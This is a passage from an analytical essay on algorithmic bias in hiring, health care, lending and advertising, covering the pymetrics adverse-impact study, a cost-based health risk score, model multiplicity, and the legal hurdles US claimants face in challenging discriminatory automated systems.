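Bommasani and colleagues calculated pass rates by race separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. A gap counted as adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and was too large to be likely by chance. With hundreds of positions, some would fail the second test by chance alone, so the researchers applied a statistical correction to limit false alarms. After the correction, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) against Asian applicants.

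These positions attracted a disproportionate share of applications: 25.87% of all those from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes these figures as shares of applicants, but the actual shares are higher. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.

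Many of these applications succeeded, so the percentages do not measure how many opportunities people lost. The researchers estimated that if pymetrics had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group in each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through, or 7.45% and 3.75% of all applications from each group. These estimates of excess rejections assume that an unbiased process would pass every group at the same rate.

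There was little adverse impact against women as a whole, but about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

The games collect no names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to the poverty line may take fewer risks than someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the clients' existing workforces, from which the models learned, were not very diverse. She stresses that the study contains no causal evidence for either explanation.

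### How averages hid the disparities

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled applications across positions and found no racial disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American law. Pooling the new data gives a similar result. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths standard.

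Such an average can easily hide bias in a few positions. Suppose a vendor screens for ten positions, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. Sixty white applicants pass the screen for every position. For each of nine positions, 58 Black applicants pass, but only 30 pass for the tenth. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.50 for the tenth position but 0.92 for all ten together. Opposite biases can also cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for jobs in finance. Dilution by the other positions probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

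Even grouping positions by occupation hid the disparities, except in architecture and engineering. The Uniform Guidelines assess each job separately because they were written to catch discrimination by a single employer. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor's results should also be assessed job by job, but New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers.

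### Who was rejected every time

The study also tested whether the same people kept being rejected. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. That share would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, and about 42% if a single identical screen had made every decision.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, failed every time. The same rough calculation predicts fewer than one. Rejection rates vary by position, so the researchers calculated a more careful baseline from the rate at each position. The observed rate of failing every time was above this baseline for every number of applications.

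Only 42 models were shared between employers, and few of these people applied to two employers that used the same one. But pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so even different models scored the same performance. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a good shared algorithm would respond to a person's new skills and credentials. But a pymetrics applicant who did badly at the games had to wait most of a year to try again.

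Applying to more positions would have lowered an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics rerun a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people, the least successful of whom passed 52 models. When the researchers restricted each person to a more realistic set of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

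Bommasani and colleagues checked whether any hiring process would produce the same pattern by looking at an earlier experiment, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. These companies probably used a mixture of human and automated screening from different vendors. Repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. For example, 28.9% of fictitious applicants who applied to four jobs heard back from none, compared with an expected 33.3%.

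Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repetition at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful employers deciding independently would still tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics study has no independent measure of applicants' quality, so it does not show how many of the people who failed every time deserved to fail.

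This gap does not affect the racial disparities, because a disparate-impact claim begins with pass rates. However, about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Only 16% listed the United States as their country and more than half listed none, so American law may not apply to many of the positions. The researchers also could not tell whether the models predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so the disparities do not prove that any employer broke the law.

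The study did not compare the models with human recruiters assessing the same people, so its evidence does not support Stanford HAI's statement that these tools "increase racial bias." Kline and his co-authors found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of the positions they tested. That is not far from the 10.6% at pymetrics, although the two studies measured different things.

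### What a shared system makes easier

Investigating the human recruiters at 156 employers would have required 156 separate inquiries. Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in monoculture here. Discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when one algorithm ranks everyone, because its ranking directly explains who gets hired. When employers use many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

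Combining records from employers that use the same screen can also overcome the problem of small numbers. If 50 employers each pass 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, their combined records show 500 of 1,000 men passing and 350 of 1,000 women, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This works because the screen is identical everywhere. The pymetrics averages hid disparities because they mixed results from hundreds of different models.

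The same distinction limits how much a single correction can fix. If every company uses the same model, the vendor can fix it once for all of them, whereas nobody can retrain every recruiter in an industry at once. Pymetrics had 555 models, so changing the games or the general training method could improve them all, but repairing one model would help only the applicants for the positions it served. The company's efforts to remove bias had not prevented the disparities, even though outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, had confirmed that seven of its models were built to avoid adverse impact.

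When employers share a vendor, rejected applicants may also have a common defendant, as in the continuing lawsuit against the software company Workday that HR Dive mentions in its report on the study. But only someone with the vendor's records can see the pattern clearly. Bana told Smith that, as far as the researchers know, no other independent team has had this kind of access. She had expected pymetrics to exemplify best practice because it published audits, and she suspects that employers take such audits at face value. Her colleague Rishi Bommasani advises vendors to measure adverse impact separately for each model, and employers to ask for the results before they buy.

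Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

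## Why a biased system is hard to correct once it is in use

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models, yet some of them still had racial disparities. Such repairs fail partly because, by the time anyone notices a bias, the system relies on old data and other companies' products, and its users have built their work around it. The vendor may have trained the program to predict the wrong thing. Permitted inputs may act as proxies for a protected trait, and past decisions may distort the data that the program learns from next. Often no single company controls the whole system, and the organization using it may no longer have the staff to work without it.

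### A risk score that treated cost as need

The effect of predicting the wrong thing is clearest in a study of American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so commercial software helps to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

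The software gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

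The software did not use race. The fault lay in its target, the outcome it was trained to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the vendor had trained the software to predict the cost of their care. Cost is easy to measure from insurance claims, and care for sicker people generally costs more. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a vendor that checked only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

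To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program probably couldn't achieve that much, because it would have to predict the illnesses that the simulation used. When the researchers trained their own programs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the program predicted cost, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illness.

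The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then changed the training target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the data and the training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital's doctors had a chance to correct the scores and mostly did not, which adds support to the view that software is easier to fix than people. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised it to 26.9%.

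However, the repair needed unusually good conditions. The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, and the vendor cooperated. Even then, they measured the 84% reduction on stored data, and in 2019 the vendor still only planned to include improvements in a future version. Other vendors would have had to make the same change separately, since the whole industry used cost as its target.

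Hiring may also lack a measure as good as a count of illnesses. The obvious target for the shop chain's screen to predict is supervisors' ratings of staff, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender bias affects these ratings too. Software may therefore be easier to fix than people only when someone has found the cause of the bias, has a better target and can make the vendor use it.

### Proxies and feedback

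Leaving race out of the health-care software did not prevent the bias, and removing proxies for race as well is hard. American lenders have tried for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models for discrimination. Some lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists and ban those on the red list. If a model still produces a disparity, most lenders remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrows.

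Removing an input can work for a simple model with few inputs. But if the vendor removed postcodes from the shop chain's screen, a complex model could recover much of the same information from commuting times, schools and previous employers. Most interviewees thought complex systems needed newer methods. One engineer called removing inputs one by one "an old school method" that no longer works.

A system's own decisions can also keep a bias going. If the shop chain retrains its screen on the people it hired, its files will show which hires did badly, but not which rejected applicants would have done well. Shared algorithms can fail to learn for the same reason.

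Similar feedback can occur in policing, where recorded crime depends partly on how closely the police watch an area. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other. If each patrol records the same number of crimes, the first district will account for 60% of recorded crime. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 and 40 again the next year. More records of this kind will never show that the districts have equal crime. Someone has to gather information the system does not produce, for example by surveying residents about crime.

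### Suppliers and staff who depend on the tool

The hospital could have moved its threshold, but only the vendor could change what the score predicted. Longer supply chains make repair harder. A credit score reflects income, so it carries differences in employment and pay into lending, and a lender may then combine the score with its own model. Chien and colleagues list such cascading bias among the problems researchers need to address. A lender can stop buying a biased score but cannot rebuild it. Black and colleagues point out that American fair-lending law applies to companies that provide credit but not to vendors of credit scores.

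Switching a system off may be impractical too. The shop chain's screen sends 850 of 2,000 applicants to recruiters, who would have to read all 2,000 files without it. If the chain has cut its recruiting staff since it bought the screen, it will be tempted to keep using the biased version until a better one is ready.

The way a company organises its staff can also make bias harder to correct. Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias, so that nobody can put race into a model. At some, the modellers may not see the test results. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but had no way of knowing how. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can use it, for fear that repeated tests could reveal information about race.

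Even when testers find a less discriminatory model, executives can decide that it is not worth adopting. One interviewee described modellers who would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of predictive power because the existing one scored 0.50. That is a 2% drop, and the same person pointed out that a company might let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it.

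The interviews did not include smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers too favourably. But the companies covered have had legal duties and inspections for decades, so the obstacles are probably at least as large in industries without such duties and inspections.

### Why equally accurate models can differ in fairness

Executives have less reason to refuse a fairer model if it is just as accurate, and such a model often exists. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well. Two models each judge 900 of the 1,000 correctly, but they make different mistakes:

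| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good male applicants rejected | 10 | 25 |
| Good female applicants rejected | 40 | 25 |
| Poor male applicants passed | 25 | 25 |
| Poor female applicants passed | 25 | 25 |
| Men passed | 265 (53%) | 250 (50%) |
| Women passed | 235 (47%) | 250 (50%) |

Both models are 90% accurate, but only Model A passes men more often. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many such models. It arises because training involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, and these choices can produce different models that fit the data about equally well.

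In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million models on public credit, employment and mortgage data. The spread between the highest and lowest disparity was often about 20%, while the spread in accuracy was almost always below 5%. Renting the computing power would have cost about $165.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when a company can stop retraining its model. The company sets a value on reducing the disparity and compares it with the cost of training another model. If it values a reduction of one percentage point at $10,000 and a new model costs $100, it should continue until the next model is expected to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 points. Their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected reduction, at a chosen confidence level such as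 95%. The company could show this calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched enough for a less biased model. In their experiments, further models brought only tiny improvements after about 60 had been trained, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

Commercial results may be less impressive because the researchers trained on samples of only 3,000 records. A lender may have millions, and models trained on more data tend to differ less. The model that looks fairest on test data may also do worse on new applicants. Retraining also leaves the target unchanged, so a thousand versions of the health-care software could all have used cost as a measure of need.

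*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that some researchers see multiplicity as an opportunity to choose fairer models, while others worry that it makes predictions arbitrary. An applicant like Alice, whom one model misses and another finds, may lose out simply because of a random choice during training.

### What a claimant needs to find an alternative

If an employer proves that its screening system serves a business need, the rejected applicant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. She seems to need her own model to do this, and building one takes expertise, data and computing power. The employer may refuse to share its model and training data, citing trade secrecy, or may not have them because it bought the system from a vendor she has not sued.

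Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, offer a way to show that a better model is possible without building it. On a graph with the gap between groups on one axis and prediction error on the other, the lowest achievable error for each size of gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier cannot become fairer without becoming less accurate. If the employer's model lies well above the frontier, a fairer model with the same accuracy should exist.

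Finding the frontier for a large model would normally mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derive a formula for the frontier's shape. Under their assumptions, a larger model or more training data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape. If *N* is the size of the model and *D* the number of training records, the part of the error that depends on them shrinks roughly in line with 1/*N*^α + 1/*D*^β, where α and β are positive constants. The claimant trains small models with different balances between accuracy and fairness, uses them to estimate the formula's constants, and calculates where the frontier would lie for a model as large as the employer's. The formula has seven constants, so as few as seven small models could be enough, although more would be better.

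The claimant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, the approximate size of the employer's model and the amount of data used to train it. This is much less than the whole model, but most of it must come from the defendant. That dependence and the low cost of computing in the experiments by Hays and colleagues suggest that access to data is a bigger obstacle for claimants than computing power.

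Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, with 10,000 records and 20 inputs, and found that several sets of constants could fit the same results. They also do not know whether a court would accept proof that an alternative exists without seeing the alternative itself. A June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, would make the claimant's task harder by requiring "particular evidence" of an available, equally effective alternative. An employer could then argue that even a very small loss of accuracy rules an alternative out.

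### Two repairs that the government imposed

Regulators can require a company to repair a biased system without waiting for a rejected applicant to design the repair. Meta's 2022 settlement covered the delivery of housing adverts on Facebook as well as their targeting. An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advert, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it. In 2023 Meta introduced a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing advert with those of the eligible audience. If the two differ, the system adjusts who sees the advert next.

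This addresses the part of the process that Meta controls. If an advertiser chooses a mostly white eligible audience, matching delivery to that audience will preserve the imbalance. Equal delivery also does not show that more people found homes, since Meta could narrow a gap by showing an advert less often to the group that had been seeing it more.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order against Rite Aid removed the company's facial recognition system altogether, banning its use for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. Deleting the algorithms matters because a trained model still reflects the original images after they are deleted. Extending the duty to other companies also deals with part of the supply-chain problem.

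But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the order changed little for its customers. A ban on software also leaves security guards to decide whom to follow, and their mistakes are harder to count. Neither remedy identified the people who had missed a housing advert or been wrongly treated as shoplifters by staff.

### When correcting for race becomes a legal risk

Meta's system needs estimates of race to detect a racial gap. Using race to correct a model is legally riskier than using it to detect a gap, because people who lose out from the correction may claim disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race, so the shop chain could not lower its threshold of 70 only for Black applicants.

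The law on less direct methods is unsettled. A developer can penalize racial disparities when training a model, or train many models without using race and then compare their results for each group. Many lenders avoid the first method, but some that Black and colleagues studied were comfortable with the second. Black and colleagues think that many of the methods lenders avoid would pass a careful legal review.

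Fear of such claims predates the recent rulings. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

In 2023 the Supreme Court's Harvard decision barred universities from using race in admissions. Andrea Lucas, then a commissioner and later chair of the EEOC, argued in a speech that the ruling probably had no immediate, direct effect on employment law, which was already stricter. According to Lucas (2025), the decision brought the rules for universities closer to those for employers.

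*Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, concerned Louisiana's use of race to draw a second electoral district with a Black majority, partly to comply with the Voting Rights Act. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the court held that the Act had not required the district, so complying with it could not justify the use of race. But FindLaw notes that compliance with the Act, "when properly construed", can still justify some use of race.

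The Office of Legal Counsel relies on these cases to argue, much more broadly, that even a race-neutral change to hiring is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by training 60 models without using race and choosing one because it rejects fewer Black applicants. But the opinion leaves in place the Title VII rule that an employer can be liable for refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. An employer could therefore face a claim whether or not it switches models.

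Courts can still hear private disparate-impact claims, and they may not go that far. *Callais* concerned a state, and the Constitution's equal protection guarantee does not directly bind private employers. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the government may not pressure private companies into discrimination that it could not practise itself.

The uncertainty still discourages companies from correcting their systems, and lenders now face less legal risk if they do nothing. De Kervor and Levine, two lawyers who criticise the administration's policy, report that the Justice Department concluded in a second opinion, dated 12 June 2026, that the main federal law against credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The federal consumer finance regulator has also removed disparate impact from its rules under that law, although Black and colleagues note that courts have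 consistently found that the law covers it.

A correction is easier to defend if the organisation has a reason for it other than race. The health-care researchers needed data on patients' race to discover the bias, but the revised software did not use it. A hospital could justify the new target as a better measure of medical need even if every patient were white. The shop chain could similarly defend training its screen on sales figures instead of punctuality if sales were a better measure of good work.

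## Getting a claim heard and proving a disparity

A company under no outside pressure can leave a biased system as it is. Getting it fixed therefore depends largely on whether the people it rejects can get a court to hear them, and few have. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) reviewed 559 American federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI played a part in the dispute. Only 22 concerned discrimination or systemic bias, a share the paper gives as 4.69%. The corresponding share is 14.88% in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

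The paper also gives 3.94% for the same 22 opinions. That is their share of all 559, while 4.69% is their share of a smaller total of 469. The totals differ only in how many opinions they include about the use of AI in the legal process, such as a court filing drafted with a chatbot. The larger total includes 217 of these and the smaller one 127. Neither total suits the comparison well, because a badly drafted filing has little to do with the harm AI does to the public. Without that category, 342 opinions remain and discrimination makes up 6.4% of them, still less than half its share of incidents.

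The search probably missed some discrimination cases. The researchers looked for the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept an opinion only if the term appeared in its first ten pages. Judges in discrimination cases may write about an algorithm or a score instead. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), a ruling on housing adverts, refer to an "ad-delivery algorithm" but use neither phrase. The review also leaves out state courts and any case that settled before a federal judge wrote an opinion.

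The incident figure combines 32 incidents of unequal performance across groups with 115 of "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", which can include offensive stereotypes that break no anti-discrimination law. The database relies on public reports, so it misses bias that nobody has noticed. Each share also depends on what else is in the collection. Companies often sue one another over patents and copyright, and the 135 opinions in those cases would lower the share for discrimination even if every discrimination claim succeeded. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that courts neglect algorithmic bias. The small number of opinions is stronger evidence, even allowing for those the search missed.

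### Showing a personal injury

Yu and Hutson point to several barriers that can end a case before a judge considers whether a system was biased. One is standing, the requirement that a person show sufficient injury before a court will hear the claim. Federal courts require a concrete, personal injury that the defendant probably caused and that a ruling is likely to remedy.

Sergio Ramirez's case shows how strict this can be. In 2011 he tried to buy a Nissan in California. The dealer ran a credit check with the agency TransUnion, whose report flagged Ramirez as a match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, and Ramirez's wife had to buy it in her own name.

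Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five of the nine justices held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had standing to claim damages over the alerts. The alerts for the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, and the majority compared them to a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. The court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in all 8,185 cases, but the majority held that a violation of the law is not in itself an "injury in fact".

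The woman who scored 69 on the shop chain's screen would probably meet this test. She lost an interview, and the majority cited discriminatory treatment as an example of a harm that Congress can let people sue over. The screen also took three points from women who would have scored 90. It treated them just as unfairly, but because they still got interviews, they may have no injury for which a federal court could award damages. The risk of a future rejection would not be enough for damages either, though an applicant who was about to apply again might be able to seek a court order to change the screen.

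People who never saw an advert are in a worse position, as the Fourth Circuit's *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025) illustrates. Opiotennione, who was 55, was looking for a home to rent around Washington, D.C., in 2018 and early 2019. Several property companies had set their Facebook adverts for apartments there to reach people aged 50 or younger. She never saw the adverts and bought a home instead. When she learned about the age limit, she sued under local anti-discrimination and consumer laws. Her evidence of unequal treatment was unusually direct, because the companies had chosen the age range themselves.

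The three judges agreed that Opiotennione lacked standing. They observed that millions of people, including many under 50, had used Facebook without seeing the adverts. She replied that she had lost an equal chance of seeing them, but the court wanted to know how that had affected her in particular. She had scrolled through her News Feed and waited for adverts to appear, but had not searched for the apartments or contacted the companies, whose websites were open to anyone.

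She also could not show that she would have seen the adverts without the age limit. The companies had also targeted people with certain interests, such as pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's software then chose which eligible users saw each advert. Under the ruling's reasoning, the more selection steps an automated advertising system has, the harder it is for one person to prove that the discriminatory step made the difference. Facebook let users ask why they were seeing an advert, but this did not help people who never received it.

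Rosemarie Vargas, the lead plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case, got further. She was a disabled Hispanic single mother looking for a home in New York. When Facebook's Marketplace showed her nothing in Manhattan, she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search. The friend received more adverts, for places that suited Vargas better. Two of the three judges held that this was enough for standing. They did not require her to name the adverts she had missed, since her complaint was that Facebook had concealed them.

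The dissenting judge objected that Vargas had not said whether her friend's extra results were paid adverts, the only kind that advertisers could target. The Ninth Circuit majority answered that some plausibly were. Vargas was entitled to try to prove it, though she would lose the case on its merits if she could not.

The Fourth Circuit distinguished Vargas's case because she had searched for housing and received less than her friend. That is a thin basis for such different outcomes. As with the Apple Card couples, comparing two people is a poor test of discrimination, and search results can differ for many innocent reasons. But the comparison did show the court a particular person who had missed something. The Vargas ruling is not binding precedent, while the ruling against Opiotennione binds federal trial courts in five states.

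Some claimants who have standing still never reach a judge, because the terms of an online service can require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Yu and Hutson describe such clauses as a recurring way for defendants to keep cases out of court.

### Evidence that the other side holds

A claimant in the United States must describe facts that make her claim plausible before discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents, so she needs some evidence to get the rest. The dissenting judge in *Vargas* would also have stopped the case at this point, because the complaint did not rule out that Facebook had no suitable homes to show the plaintiff.

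The basic statistical case against the shop chain requires only four numbers: how many men and women applied, and how many of each passed. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women passed, or 42.5% of all applicants. If sex made no difference, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 2.2 percentage points between groups of this size. This typical gap is called a standard deviation, and the actual gap of 15 points is nearly seven times as large. Since 1977 the Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. A statistician could do the calculation in minutes, but the applicant does not have the four numbers, and she needs other records for the rest of her case.

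| What she needs to establish | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Software scored her application | Records of how the chain processed it | Chain |
| Women pass less often than men | Applications and passes for each sex | Chain or vendor |
| The screen causes the gap | Results at each stage of hiring | Chain and vendor |
| The score does not predict good work | Studies comparing scores with performance | Vendor |
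| A fairer alternative exists | The model, its training data and earlier test results | Vendor |

Katyal (2026) argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, that many algorithms resist discovery because they are proprietary. She also described an American Civil Liberties Union complaint against Facebook over job adverts that employers had aimed only at men. The union's lawyers struggled to identify plaintiffs because, as one of them explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

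Outsiders can sometimes test a system without the company's records. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, describes how German journalists examined software that rated job candidates' personalities from video interviews. Adding a bookcase to the background or changing the tint of the picture significantly changed the ratings. That is good evidence that the software was unreliable, but a rejected candidate would still have to connect the fault to her rejection. If the case went to trial, she would need an expert to explain the model, and the company would probably call its own expert to disagree.

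Some discrimination claims require proof of intent. Black video makers who accused YouTube of restricting their content because of race lost their discrimination claim for lack of such evidence. But a disparate-impact claim under Title VII does not require it. Metcalf and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they argue that claimants have to prove intent, as do Yu and Hutson when they count it among the obstacles under Title VII.

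### When vendor and deployer blame each other

A claimant must also decide whom to sue. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that when an organisation starts using an AI system, others have usually already made many of the important decisions about it. The chain could argue that it bought the screen from specialists and does not know how the screen calculates scores. The vendor could reply that it has never rejected anyone, and that the chain supplied the personnel files and set the threshold at 70. Both arguments would have some merit, because the model lowered women's scores, but whether a particular woman lost an interview as a result depended on where the chain had set the threshold.

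The Facebook cases illustrate both parts of this argument. The property companies benefited because Facebook's software, rather than the companies, chose who saw each advert. Opiotennione had also sued Facebook over adverts for financial services, and a court in California had found that she lacked standing in that case too.

In *Vargas*, Facebook argued that advertisers were free to use its targeting tools without discriminating. It also relied on section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. The majority rejected both arguments. It treated Facebook as a co-developer of the adverts because Facebook had created the categories, used its own algorithms to work out who belonged in them, and given advertisers menus for excluding people. Facebook also called the tools neutral because every kind of advertiser could use them, but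 the complaint alleged that it had promoted them specifically to housing advertisers.

Other platforms have had more success with section 230. Yu and Hutson cite *Force v. Facebook*, in which another appeals court used the law to bar claims that Facebook's recommendations had spread content linked to terrorist attacks. The court never decided whether the recommendations had caused any harm.

In employment cases, blaming the vendor is a weak defence for the deployer. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held Duke Power responsible for using two commercial tests it had bought. The vendor's own liability is less settled, because Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and a software company is not obviously any of these. A federal court has nevertheless allowed applicants to sue Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 14 of the 22 discrimination opinions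 that Yu and Hutson found, people sued an organisation that used AI, and in seven they sued a company that owned it.

The division of responsibility may therefore weaken a claimant's evidence more than her legal rights. The chain is easier to sue, but the vendor has the model. She can ask the court to order the vendor to produce documents without suing it, but then she must argue with both companies' lawyers about trade secrets.

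### The case that algorithms are easier to challenge than people

Kim and Eisler think existing law is better suited to algorithms than to people. They argue that most scholars have mistaken claimants' lack of information for a weakness in the law, which could deal with the results of algorithms if claimants could see them.

Kim and Eisler argue first that algorithms are more consistent than managers. A manager may judge identical CVs differently depending on the time of day, the order of the pile or their mood, so a gap between groups could reflect hundreds of unrelated judgements. An algorithm gives the same weight to the same inputs for every applicant, which makes a gap much easier to trace to one practice. Large language models add some randomness, but Kim and Eisler argue that the overall pattern remains stable. In an experiment they cite, such models evaluated about 361,000 CVs, and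 the racial and gender disparities persisted over 500 repetitions.

Investigators can also rerun an algorithm. Title VII requires a claimant to identify a "particular employment practice", and claims about human decisions often fail on this requirement. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), women tried to sue over pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million employees. The Supreme Court held that they could not, because Walmart had left the decisions to thousands of local managers and the women had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. If one program had made those decisions, the women could have identified it as the practice they were challenging.

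Rerunning the program would also help with the later steps of a case. An employer can defend a manager's decision by citing an overall impression of the candidate, but it would have to explain why a model needs particular inputs. The claimant can propose removing one of those inputs, and an expert can measure the effect.

Kim and Eisler call the third property flatness. A manager's decision may combine official criteria, unconscious prejudice, office culture and personal feelings, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A model may contain billions of numbers, but it is a single process with defined inputs and a defined output. Kim and Eisler use this point to answer the complaint that algorithms are black boxes. An expert can establish a disparity by running the model on a set of applicants and comparing the results by race, without knowing how the model works inside. If the employer's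 own engineers cannot explain the model either, the employer will find it harder to show that the model serves a business need.

This is persuasive for a fixed model that a company applies to everyone and whose decision is final, but many commercial systems are different. Suppose the shop chain's vendor retrains its screen every three months, and 250 men and 250 women apply each quarter. The screen passes 125 men every quarter, but it passes 50 women in the first quarter and 100 in each of the others. Over the year, 500 men and 350 women pass, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.70, below the four-fifths standard. But the ratio was 0.40 for the first version and exactly 0.80 for the other three, so the vendor could argue that it has already withdrawn the only version that failed. A woman rejected in June would have a weaker case than the yearly figures suggest, and a woman rejected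 in February could rerun her application only if the vendor had kept the old model.

Customisation causes a similar difficulty. Pymetrics had 555 models, so applicants to different employers usually could not point to a single model that had rejected them all. Kim and Eisler's argument still works for each position, since one model typically assessed everyone who applied for it. It works less well for a joint claim against the vendor, which might have to be based on something the models share, such as the games or the training method.

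Human review brings back some of the uncertainty that Kim and Eisler associate with managers. If recruiters see only the applicants who score 70 or more, an expert can test the threshold on its own. If they see every application with a score beside it, the outcome depends on how much each recruiter trusts the score. Title VII partly addresses this by letting a claimant challenge the whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That helps her bring the claim, but she still lacks the separate evidence of the algorithm's effect that was supposed to make algorithms easier to challenge.

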